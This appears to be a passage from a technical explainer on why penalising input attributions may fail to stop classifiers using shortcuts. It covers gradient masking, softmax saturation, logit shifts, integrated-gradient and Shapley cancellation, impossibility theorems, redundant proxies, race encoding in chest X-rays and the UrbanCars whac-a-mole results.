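Defenders of the penalty can reply that real models are often smooth enough. If the curvature is low compared with the gaps between training values, the bound $Bd^2/4$ is small, and a zero gradient at the training points means that the feature has little effect between them. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) makes a similar assumption in its theoretical analysis, where the model's output and its attribution map must both have bounded rates of change. When the attribution is the input gradient, bounding its rate of change limits the curvature.

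Statistical learning theory offers another reply. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, consider a model that satisfies a constraint on its attributions at $k$ randomly drawn examples. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ is now a chosen risk of error, its average violation on new examples is at most

$$2R_k + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2k}} .$$

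The violation is a score between 0 and 1. $R_k$ measures how well the available models' violation scores could match random signs. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the second term is about 0.047. If $R_k$ is small too, gradients that are near zero on the training images will usually be near zero on new images from the same source.

The smoothstep classifier satisfies this guarantee. New images from the same source also have a patch strength of 0 or 1, so the gradient is zero on all of them, but the patch still decides every prediction. The guarantee covers the gradient at new examples, but not the output at values between those examples or at combinations of values absent from the data.

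A ReLU network's gradient is constant within each region between its kinks. If training examples fall in every region and the shortcut's gradient is zero at all of them, it is zero throughout every region, and the network ignores the shortcut. Pukdee and colleagues use this property to analyse two-layer networks, assuming that the data can fall in any region, as Gaussian data can. In the two-unit network above, no image falls in the region between 0.25 and 0.75. A few images with faint patches would fall there and reveal the nonzero gradient.

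Even when gradients match their targets at the training examples, they may not match on new data. Pukdee and colleagues trained two-layer networks to match the gradients of a known target function at 20 examples. They compared their proposed method with a plain penalty, similar to Ross and colleagues' but without weight decay. On new data, the plain penalty produced gradients further from the target's than their method did. Twenty examples is a small number, but the lack of weight decay is consistent with Heo and colleagues' account.

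Strong smoothing therefore makes the local penalty more effective, but it also weakens the model's use of core features. Ghitu and colleagues explain that weight decay applies regardless of which features matter, so it hampers learning from the lesion as well as from the patch. Telling a malignant lesion from a benign one probably requires curvature, unlike a rule that is linear in the core feature. Heo and colleagues add that the penalty can also smooth the whole model, because training can lower the masked gradients by lowering all the gradients.

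Heo and colleagues' measurements on Decoy-MNIST show that a small gradient can mislead. In their images, one half is a digit and the other half is a decoy that reveals the label. The median size of the gradient on the decoy was 0.0023 after training with the gradient penalty and 6.7 after training with interval bound propagation. But the ratio of the decoy's gradient to the digit's was 0.26 in the first network and 0.05 in the second. Relative to the digit, the first network was therefore about five times as sensitive to the decoy, despite its far smaller gradient there. On photographs of plant leaves, the gradient penalty moved the highlighted pixels from the background to only a small part of the leaf, which Heo and colleagues attribute to over-smoothing.

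The skin images give less certain evidence of the same drawback. With the gradient penalty, accuracy on benign images without a patch rose from 55.9% to 67.1%, while accuracy on malignant images fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the model became more likely to answer "benign" overall, rather than because it used the lesion less well. The results for malignant images also varied widely over three training runs.

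On six classes from Salient-Imagenet, a set of photographs with masks for irrelevant regions, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 88.3% with the penalty alone. Most of this loss was avoidable, because when Heo and colleagues combined the penalty with training on perturbed inputs, accuracy was 94.6% and the network was less sensitive to the background. Some loss on ordinary test photographs should be expected when a model stops using a helpful background.

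## Can an attribution be small for reasons other than disuse?

Yes, an attribution can be small even where the output is steep. The smoothstep classifier avoided the penalty because its logit was flat at every training image. But many attribution scores multiply the slope by another quantity or add slopes of opposite sign, so the score can be close to zero when the slopes are not.

### Gradient masking

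Researchers first encountered the problem while studying adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Attackers usually find the alteration by following the model's gradient, so a model with tiny or misleading gradients appears to resist attack. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, named this gradient masking and showed that an attacker can get around it by training a substitute model to imitate the defended one, computing the alterations on the substitute, and using them against the original.

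Papernot and colleagues attacked a defended model that had been trained on images with small alterations. Attacks that used the model's own gradients succeeded 10.1% of the time, while attacks computed on a substitute model succeeded 38.5% of the time. When the training alterations were twice as large, the substitute's attacks succeeded only 1.3% of the time. They concluded that training a model to withstand very small changes only masks its gradients, while training it to withstand larger ones stops the attack. Ross and colleagues' penalty concerns only infinitely small changes.

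Checking gradients at many random points may not help. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) examines CLEVER, which estimates a model's sensitivity this way. Its counterexample passes each input through a staircase function, which rounds it up to the next multiple of 1/255, before it reaches an ordinary network. The network works as before apart from a slight loss of precision, but its gradient is zero at almost every point. A continuous version replaces the jumps with steep ramps. If each ramp is a fifth as wide as a step, the gradient is still zero at four in five random points.

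A network can learn to mask its gradients without anyone designing it to. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) distinguishes defences that people design to break gradients from those that learn to break them during training. An attribution penalty makes learned masking more likely, because masking the gradient lowers the loss just as well as ignoring the feature does.

### Confident and undecided predictions

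A gradient also depends on which output the developer differentiates. Let $z$ be the logit for "benign" minus the logit for "malignant", so that the probability of "benign" is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. For the patch $x_2$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_2} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_2}, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial x_2}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = (1-2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_2} = -\tanh\!\Big(\frac{z}{2}\Big)\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_2}.$$

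Ross and colleagues square the second expression in their penalty. The table lists the size of the factor that multiplies the slope of $z$ for three choices of output.

| $z$ | $p$ | Factor for the probability | Factor for the log-probability of "benign" | Factor for the summed log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.269 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.119 | 0.762 |
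| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.964 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.999 |

The gradient of the probability nearly vanishes when the model is confident. If a patch has pushed the logit $z$ up to 8, the probability's gradient with respect to the patch is about 0.0003 times the logit's, so the model looks insensitive to the patch that made it confident. The gradient of the correct class's log-probability also nearly vanishes. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying examples with missing data, therefore scores its inputs by the logit of the predicted class.

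On a computer, the gradient can even be exactly zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that classifiers trained on voting data often gave one class a probability of exactly 1, and that their gradients then vanished because floating-point numbers have limited precision.

Saturation can also occur inside the network, and using logits does not prevent this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ the output rises by 0.993, but the gradient at $x = 1$ is only 0.034. In language models, a step called attention uses a softmax to set how much weight each earlier word gets, and the softmax's gradient is tiny when one word has nearly all the weight. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), Edin and colleagues consider this a major reason why gradient-based attribution fails in such models.

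The summed log-probabilities avoid the problem at the softmax, since their factor approaches 1 as confidence grows. Ross and colleagues observed that log-probability gradients are more even within each decision region, while probability gradients are largest near the boundary. But their penalty is zero at the boundary and weak near it. At $z = 0.2$ the factor is about 0.1, so after squaring, the penalty includes only about 1% of the squared slope, even though a small change in the patch could reverse the image's class.

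In practice, the cross-entropy loss limits this gap by pushing $z$ away from zero wherever the training data allow it. If the slope is similar everywhere, it will also show up on images the network classifies confidently. The gap matters most when the lesion leaves $z$ near zero and the patch has a steep effect only in those cases.

With $K$ classes, the derivative of the summed log-probabilities is

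$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (1 - K p_k)\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_2},$$

where $p_k$ and $z_k$ are the probability and logit of class $k$. These terms can cancel even when the model is confident. Suppose that three classes have the logits $4$, $6x_2$ and $-6x_2$. For an image without a patch, the first class has a probability of 0.965 and the other two are equally likely, so their terms cancel and the penalty is zero. A patch of strength 1 would still move the prediction to the second class. An image with the patch would reveal the dependence, since the derivative there is about −16.

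### A shift that changes no prediction

Logits do not saturate at the softmax, but their gradients have a different weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that a developer can add any function $g(x)$ to every logit without changing a single prediction:

$$\frac{e^{z_k + g}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + g}} = \frac{e^{g} e^{z_k}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

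Adding the same function $g$ of the input to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything. Suppose a classifier's logits are $6x_2 - 3$ for "benign" and 0 for "malignant", where $x_2$ represents the patch. Subtracting $6x_2 - 3$ from both makes the benign logit 0 and the malignant logit $3 - 6x_2$. The gradient of the benign logit is then zero at every input, although the patch still decides every prediction.

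Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified VGG19, a standard image classifier, by adding ten times the summed activations at the top-left corner of a late layer to every logit. Heatmaps based on the logits then highlighted that corner, whether the image showed a football or a maze. Heatmaps based on the probabilities did not change. The same kind of shift that created this false large score can also remove a true one.

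Ordinary training does not prevent this, because the cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that training does not constrain how such shifts relate to image features. However, if a developer penalises the gradient of a single logit, the network can reduce the penalty by learning a shift that cancels that gradient.

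Still, logit gradients are often informative in practice. Srinivas and Fleuret trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and replaced the pixels that the gradients ranked as least relevant. A network trained with a penalty on its gradients over the whole image ranked the pixels better than an ordinary network did. Its gradients also identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than that network's own gradients did. But this penalty did not target a useful shortcut, so the network had less to gain from masking one in its gradients.

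Penalising one class's logit also leaves the other classes' logits unconstrained. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) use this to explain a result in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*. They tested BlockMNIST, where each digit appears next to an irrelevant block. A penalty on the input gradients of the whole image lowered the block's integrated-gradients score only from 3.657 to 3.461, although accuracy fell from 99.1% to 94.6%. Their own penalty, on the gradient of $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, lowered the score to 2.259. But a shift can defeat this penalty too, because subtracting $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$ from every logit makes the penalty zero without changing any prediction.

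The gradient of the difference between two logits does not shrink as the softmax saturates or vanish at the decision boundary, and a shift shared by both logits cancels out. With more than two classes, a developer needs enough differences to connect every class. Even then, a zero gradient applies only to the inputs tested.

### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Integrated gradients include the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so a feature that equals its baseline value scores zero in every model. With a baseline of 0, the patch feature scores zero in any image without a patch, even though the smoothstep classifier calls such an image malignant because it has no patch. With a black baseline image, every black pixel also scores zero, so a penalty on integrated gradients could not discourage a network from using a black sticker.

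Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed how much the baseline matters. They compared two networks that gave identical outputs for the same handwritten digits, although one took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The heatmaps differed when the baseline was zero, which is black in the first encoding and white in the second, but agreed when the baseline was a black image for both networks.

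Slopes along the path can also cancel. Let the difference between the logits be $z = 6x_2(2x_1 - 1)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$. The slope with respect to the patch is $12x_1 - 6$, so the patch receives

$$(1-0)\int_0^1 (12\alpha - 6)\,d\alpha = 0.$$

The patch lowers $z$ along the first half of the path and raises it along the second, and these effects cancel. Removing the patch from this image lowers $z$ from 6 to 0, but a heatmap would suggest that the classifier uses only the border, which receives the whole change of 6. The input gradient is 6 here, so it would reveal the dependence. Some versions of the method average over many baselines, which avoids a score that is zero merely because the input equals one baseline but does not prevent cancellation.

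### Shapley values

Shapley values average a feature's effect over the orders in which the features become known, and these effects can cancel as well. Suppose that border regularity and the patch are each either present or absent, independently and with equal probability. A classifier gives these values of $z$, where a positive value means "benign":

| | No patch | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular border | 3 | −3 |
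| Regular border | −1 | 1 |

Adding or removing the patch reverses every prediction. Now take the image with a regular border and a patch. With nothing known, the expected output is 0. If the patch becomes known first, the expectation falls to −1, a change of −1. If the border becomes known first, the expectation stays at 0, and the patch then raises it to 1, a change of +1. The average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(-1) + 1\big] = 0.$$

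The patch has a Shapley value of zero, although removing it would change the diagnosis. Observational and interventional Shapley values agree here because the two features are independent. For irregular borders, the value is 2 without a patch and −2 with one, so an audit that included such images would detect the patch's effect.

Attribution methods also miss features in trained networks. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) gave random labels to bird photographs and then altered the images of one class, for example with a watermark or a blur. Only the alteration could predict the label, so any network with high accuracy had to use it. They then applied five attribution methods to the networks that exceeded 95% accuracy.

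No method consistently placed all of its attribution on the altered area. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% there when the area covered 40% of the image. A map that didn't depend on the model would have scored about 40%. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. These networks were trained without an attribution penalty, so nothing in their training pushed the feature's attribution down.

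### When every gradient shrinks

A gradient can also become small because the whole model has become less sensitive. Dividing all the logits by 100 doesn't change any predicted class, but it divides every gradient on the logits by 100 and their squares by 10,000. The core feature still matters as much relative to the shortcut as before. Shrinking the logits increases the cross-entropy, with the loss on an example with $z = 8$ rising from about 0.0003 to about 0.65, but a large enough penalty can outweigh this increase.

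The size of a gradient also depends on the input's units. If the patch raises the logit by 6 as its brightness goes from 0 to 1, the slope is 6. The same slope is about 0.024 if brightness is measured in grey levels from 0 to 255. A developer needs to know the feature's range before calling its gradient small.

Heo and colleagues measured gradients on Decoy-MNIST that show how large the overall shrinkage can be. Dividing each network's median decoy gradient by its decoy-to-digit ratio suggests a typical digit gradient of about 0.009 in the penalised network and about 130 in the one trained with interval bound propagation.

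The ratio is not a reliable measure of dependence either. When the decoy pointed to a random wrong digit at test time, the penalised network was 72.5% accurate, while the interval-trained network was 68.1% accurate even though its ratio was much lower. Heo and colleagues suggest that interval training made the network use the digit more but did not fully suppress the decoy, which fills half the image and reveals the label in every pixel. A network trained with both methods had a small decoy gradient and a low ratio, and was 96.9% accurate.

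### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues' result on complete and linear attribution methods means that no rule based on the score at one example, such as a carefully chosen threshold, can work for every model in a rich class. They treat the question as a hypothesis test in which someone sees only the score and must decide whether the feature has no effect within a distance $\delta$ of the example or changes the output by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in that range.

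The test's specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that ignore the feature in that range, that it clears the model. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that depend on the feature, that it detects the dependence. Their main theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

If a test has at least a 90% chance of clearing any model that ignores the feature, it cannot guarantee more than a 10% chance of detecting a model that uses it. Flagging each model with 10% probability, regardless of its attribution score, would achieve the same guarantee.

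The theorem has two conditions besides completeness and linearity. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the example, with some of the baseline lying outside the range under study. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition when the behaviour of interest is piecewise linear.

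An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0, the example 1, and the range of interest 0.8 to 1.2. One model outputs 0 everywhere. Another is very sensitive within the range, where it outputs $10(t-1)$. Below the range, its output falls in a straight line from 0 at $t = 0$ to −2 at $t = 0.8$. Both models output 0 at the baseline and at the example. Completeness requires the score to equal the output at the example minus the output at the baseline, so both models get a score of zero. Linearity extends the argument to models that add functions of other features. Changing the output at the baseline can produce any other score in the same way.

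These are worst cases, and a trained network need not be one of them, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested which features mattered by moving each one by up to 10% of its range and measuring how much the output varied. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests were on single pixels, though, so their results may not apply to patches, which cover many pixels.

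It is still possible to find out whether a model uses a feature. If the model is linear, the scores identify its behaviour correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient reliably detects sensitivity within a small enough distance of the example, but adding or removing a patch is a much larger step. Evaluating the model directly works over larger distances if its output cannot change too quickly. Assuming that the output never changes faster than the input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would have a more than 90% chance of detecting a 1% change in the output when ten features each move by 5%.

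The theorem also concerns the score at one example. A score of zero at every input would be much stronger evidence. Suppose that the patch's integrated-gradients score is zero everywhere, with a baseline of zero, and that the output's slope with respect to the patch, $g$, is continuous. For any input $x$ with a patch strength other than zero, and any $t$ between 0 and 1, the score at $tx$ is also zero, so

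$$\int_0^t g(sx)\,ds = 0 .$$

Differentiating with respect to $t$ gives $g(tx) = 0$. By continuity, the slope is also zero at inputs without a patch, so the output does not depend on the patch at any input. This argument requires the integral to vanish for every $t$, so a developer who has penalised the score only at the training images cannot use it.

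## Can the influence of a penalised input return through other inputs?

Yes, a model can ignore an input completely and still respond to the property that input records if other inputs carry the same information, as in the example of the tinted skin around a patch. Such duplicates are called redundant encodings, and they can also occur among a network's internal directions. An input that correlates with another and can stand in for it is called a proxy.

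### Two copies of one shortcut

Suppose that the skin classifier receives the strength of the patch twice, as $x_2$ and $x_3$, perhaps because two colour channels of the camera record the same brightness. The two numbers are equal in every image. A linear model computes the difference between the benign and malignant logits as

$$z = w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 - 3 = (w_2 + w_3)\,x_2 - 3 .$$

Only the sum of the weights affects the predictions, so every pair that adds up to 6 has the same cross-entropy. If the mask covers $x_2$ but not $x_3$, the penalty of Ross and colleagues is proportional to $w_2^2$ for all these pairs.

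| Weights $(w_2, w_3)$ | Penalty, in proportion | Change in $z$ if only $x_2$ goes from 0 to 1 | Change in $z$ if a real patch appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| (3, 3) | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| (0, 6) | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Training therefore moves the weight to the unpenalised copy. Weight decay alone would favour equal weights, but at Ross and colleagues' usual settings it is so much weaker than the penalty that $w_2$ ends below one millionth. A real patch still raises $z$ by 6.

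The zero score is correct here because the model ignores $x_2$, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the patch. A more faithful attribution method would also give $x_2$ a score of zero, so it would not help. Extending the mask to $x_3$ would help, but the developer has to know that $x_3$ carries the same information. A mask drawn slightly too small causes the same problem, because it leaves a rim of patch pixels uncovered.

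### A noisy proxy

Exact copies are rare, so let the second input be $x_3 = x_2 + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. To keep the algebra short, let the model predict a number $y$ that equals the patch strength, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With squared error and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on $x_2$, the average loss is

$$(1 - w_2 - w_3)^2 + \sigma^2 w_3^2 + \lambda w_2^2 .$$

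The last two terms have the same form. Noise makes the proxy costly to use, just as the penalty makes the original costly to use. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$w_2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda + \sigma^2 + \lambda\sigma^2}, \qquad w_3 = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \sigma^2 + \lambda\sigma^2}.$$

Without a penalty, the model uses only $x_2$. As $\lambda$ grows, the proxy's weight approaches $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, which is the square of its correlation with the patch. At $\lambda = 1000$ the weights are:

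| Noise variance $\sigma^2$ | Correlation of proxy and patch | Weight on $x_2$ | Weight on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.00001 | 0.990 |
| 0.25 | 0.894 | 0.0002 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.0005 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.447 | 0.0008 | 0.200 |
| 9 | 0.316 | 0.0009 | 0.100 |

The penalised weight is below 0.001 in every row, but strengthening a real patch by one unit changes the output by between 0.10 and 0.99, depending on the row. You can't tell which row applies from the size of the suppressed score.

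### A hundred small weights

A shortcut can also survive inside the mask if it is spread over many inputs. Proposition 1 of Heo and colleagues describes a regression with $D$ irrelevant inputs, each exactly equal to the label $y$, and one core input that equals $y$ plus noise of variance $1/K$. A larger $K$ means a more precise core input. The developer adds random noise to the irrelevant inputs during training and fits a linear model that should predict the label anyway. The weights are

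$$w_{\text{irrelevant}} = \frac{1}{D+K} \ \text{ each}, \qquad w_{\text{core}} = \frac{K}{D+K}.$$

For $D = 100$ and $K = 10$, each irrelevant input has a weight of about 0.009, a tenth of the core input's 0.091, but together the irrelevant inputs have a weight of 0.91. The model can average them, and the average of 100 noisy copies has a noise variance of 1/100, compared with 1/10 for the core input.

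The proof assumes that the added noise has variance 1 and that all label values are equally likely in advance. It also leaves out the training method's loss on the unperturbed examples. Adding that loss would raise the joint weight to about 0.95. The most important assumption is that each input receives independent noise. If the noise moved all 100 inputs up or down together, averaging could not remove it, and their joint weight would fall to $1/(1+K)$, about 0.09.

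Although the proposition concerns random perturbations, it carries over to the gradient penalty in this linear setting. With squared error, noise of variance $\lambda$ adds exactly $\lambda\sum_d w_d^2$ to the average loss, which is a gradient penalty of strength $\lambda$. The joint weight is then

$$\frac{D}{D + \lambda K}.$$

The penalty squares each gradient separately, so spreading an effect evenly over $D$ inputs divides its penalty by $D$. At $\lambda = 1000$, 100 irrelevant inputs retain a joint weight of only 0.01, but 100,000 retain 0.91. For comparison, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values.

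Heo and colleagues' results with neural networks are consistent with this. On their Decoy-MNIST images, training with random noise on the decoy half raised accuracy only from 15.1% to 29.5%.

Developers should therefore test the inputs that may carry a shortcut as a group. If a shortcut changes the inputs in proportions $v_1, \dots, v_D$, the relevant gradient is

$$\sum_{d=1}^{D} v_d\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_d},$$

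which is 0.91 in the example when every $v_d$ is 1. An audit that looked for single inputs with a score above 0.01 would find only the core input.

Redundancy can also hide shortcuts from tests that change the image itself. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in images with eight artificial shortcuts, including a coloured tint and a border. Changing one shortcut rarely changed the predicted class, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five training runs, whereas one that measured the change in logit difference found all eight.

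### Penalising one cue after another

Ross and colleagues deliberately used substitution in a procedure they call find-another-explanation. They train a model without a mask, then create a mask of the inputs with the largest gradients, usually those whose gradients are at least 67% as large as the largest one. They then train a second model with a penalty on the masked inputs, add the inputs with the largest gradients in that model to the mask, and repeat.

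The clearest result comes from artificial images of five by five pixels. In one class, the four corners have the same colour and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all have different colours. In the other class, neither is true. A network can use either rule to tell the classes apart, but with ordinary training it used the corner rule every time. With a penalty on the corners, the network switched to the top row. At intermediate penalties it used a mixture, and the corners' and top row's shares of the large gradients nearly always added up to one.

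The third model, with a penalty on both places, did no better than guessing. This suggests that the first two models had found all the available rules. However, Ross and colleagues had to raise the penalty a thousandfold to get this result, and they warn that the accuracy may be misleading at that strength.

On real data, the replacement was sometimes better than the original cue. The second model on Decoy-MNIST used the digit and matched the accuracy of a network trained without decoys, even though its training used no annotations marking the misleading pixels. By the last round, some of the large gradients had returned to the swatches. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the most influential words changed from round to round, while training accuracy mostly stayed high and test accuracy fluctuated. Ross and colleagues suggest using the number of accurate models as a rough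 measure of how redundant a dataset is.

### Redundant encodings and proxy use

Fairness researchers described the same problem earlier. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) list redundant encodings among the ways a classifier can discriminate. A company can replace an explicit test for membership of a protected group with a test that is equivalent in practice. Deleting the protected attribute from the data, which they call fairness through blindness, does not prevent this.

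Dwork and colleagues instead place a condition on the outputs. If two people are a distance $d$ apart for the purposes of the task, $d$ limits how much their probabilities of each outcome may differ. This condition applies whichever input carries the information. It requires an agreed measure of how similar two people are, and Dwork and colleagues regard finding one as among the hardest parts of their approach.

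A proxy can be available without affecting any decision. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) calls the availability proxy capacity and the effect on decisions proxy use. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a bank that receives applications from two mostly white postcodes and two mostly black ones. If the bank lends only in the white postcodes, it uses postcode as a proxy for race. If it lends in one postcode of each kind, perhaps because both are suburbs, postcode still affects the decision and could reveal race, but the lending rule is unrelated to race.

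Comparing outcomes between groups may not distinguish these cases. A bank that favours white postcodes can also offer loans to people who have shown little interest and will probably decline, so that its offers no longer correlate with race. Datta and colleagues therefore search the program for an intermediate result that is strongly associated with the protected attribute and influences the output. This requires access to the model's code.

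### Race in chest X-rays

Some information is spread so widely that no mask could cover it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally consider almost impossible. Their three chest X-ray collections cover about 209,000 patients. For Black patients, the networks reached an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 on new images from the same collection and 0.96 to 0.98 on images from the other collections. Predicting race from age, sex, disease and body build together gave an AUC of only about 0.65.

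Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the part of the image responsible. They divided each X-ray into nine squares and found that removing any one of them made little difference. In most cases, one square alone was almost as good as the whole image. When they covered the regions that heatmaps had highlighted, the AUC fell but was still at least 0.67. Even images reduced to four by four pixels allowed predictions better than chance. They conclude that it may be impossible to make such models "colorblind" by removing the relevant features.

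Later papers disagree about where the information about race comes from. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes race prediction from chest X-rays largely to differences in how hospitals take the images. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race prediction from heart ultrasound videos was less accurate, transferred poorly between institutions and seemed to depend on known confounders. Either way, masking one region of a chest X-ray would leave much of the information available.

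These experiments show that a network can predict race from other inputs, but that was the networks' only task, so the experiments do not show that a network trained for diagnosis uses race. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) comes closer by comparing diagnostic models whose image encoders had learned from different versions of radiology reports. The median racial gap in false-positive rates was 0.102 when the reports named the patient's race, sex and age band, and 0.092 when they contained no demographic terms, so deleting the terms removed little of the gap. Information about race elsewhere in the data could explain this, but so could differences between the groups that are unrelated to the model recognising race.

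### Suppressing one of two shortcuts

Images often contain several shortcuts, and developers may know about only one. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars to study this case in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022). The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car appears on a city or country background, beside an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both fail to match in only 0.25% of images.

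An ordinary network was 97.6% accurate on images mixed in the same proportions as the training set. The researchers then applied methods that use labels for one shortcut to reduce its influence. Group DRO gives more weight in training to the groups with the highest loss, while subsampling discards images until the groups are balanced. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both shortcuts mislead. A negative number means accuracy rose.

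| Method | Shortcut labels in training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Subsampling | Background | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Each method sharply reduced or nearly removed the loss from the labelled shortcut, but increased the loss from the other, by up to 3.9 times. Li and colleagues describe this as amplified reliance on the second shortcut. The largest increase may also have occurred because the network learned less about cars. The training set has only 8,000 images, according to the supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), and balancing the groups discards most of them.

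The effect is weaker in ordinary photographs. Many ImageNet pictures of cartons contain a watermark, and adding one to test images raised a normally trained network's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. After training meant to reduce reliance on texture, the rise was 36 points. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference is three images.

None of these methods penalises attributions, and a larger loss need not mean that the network relies more on the second shortcut. Alavi gives another explanation, using a linear model that weights each cue by the log-odds that it is right. Suppose that the car is right 90% of the time (log-odds 2.20) and each shortcut is right 95% of the time (log-odds 2.94). If only the object is misleading, the total is $2.20 + 2.94 - 2.94 = 2.20$, and the model is right. Once training removes the background's influence, the total is $2.20 -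 2.94$, or about −0.7, and the model is wrong. The object's weight has not changed, but the background no longer cancels it.

When both shortcuts mislead, the total improves from about −3.7 to −0.7. UrbanCars fits this pattern. All four label-based methods that Li and colleagues tested raised accuracy on images where both shortcuts mislead, whichever shortcut was labelled. Alavi found the same with bird photographs that had a misleading background, a misleading watermark or both. Removing the background's influence lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark misled, but raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%.

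Penalising one shortcut can reveal a second without making the model rely on it more. When two inputs are duplicates, however, penalising one increases the weight on the other. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to measure how much the output changes with the second shortcut before and after applying the penalty. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that evaluations mostly check whether a model avoids the known shortcuts, not whether it now uses relevant features.

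### When the core feature is also a proxy

Removing every input that predicts the shortcut would usually remove the core feature too, because the core feature also predicts the shortcut. In UrbanCars, the type of car predicts the background 95% of the time. The object beside the car predicts it 90.5% of the time, since the object and background match when both agree with the car ($0.95^2$) or both disagree with it ($0.05^2$). A rule that removed the best proxies for the background first would therefore remove the car before the object.

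Datta and colleagues argue that, given enough inputs, some combination will predict almost any protected attribute, so banning every such predictor would rule out most models. They count something as a perfect proxy only if it predicts the attribute and the attribute predicts it. They leave people to judge whether a given use is acceptable, because the law sometimes allows a proxy that a business needs.

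One way to decide which predictors of a shortcut a model may use is counterfactual invariance, which allows only those that stay the same when the shortcut changes. Replacing the background of a photograph does not change the car, so a model is allowed to use the car even though the car predicts the background. Removing a patch also removes the tint around it, so a model is not allowed to use the tint.

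This distinction is harder to apply to race in X-rays, because nobody can change a patient's race and take the image again. Developers can only remove parts of the image and measure what they lose. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained diagnostic networks on X-rays from one hospital and tested them on X-rays from another. They then trained a separate classifier to predict race from each network's internal features.

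| Images | AUC for race | AUC for diagnosis | Average racial gap in diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Everything except the lungs and a margin masked | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Masking removed the most information about race, but it also removed information needed for diagnosis and did not narrow the gap between racial groups. Cropping removed less information about race but barely harmed diagnosis. On new images from the first hospital, neither method made race much harder to infer.

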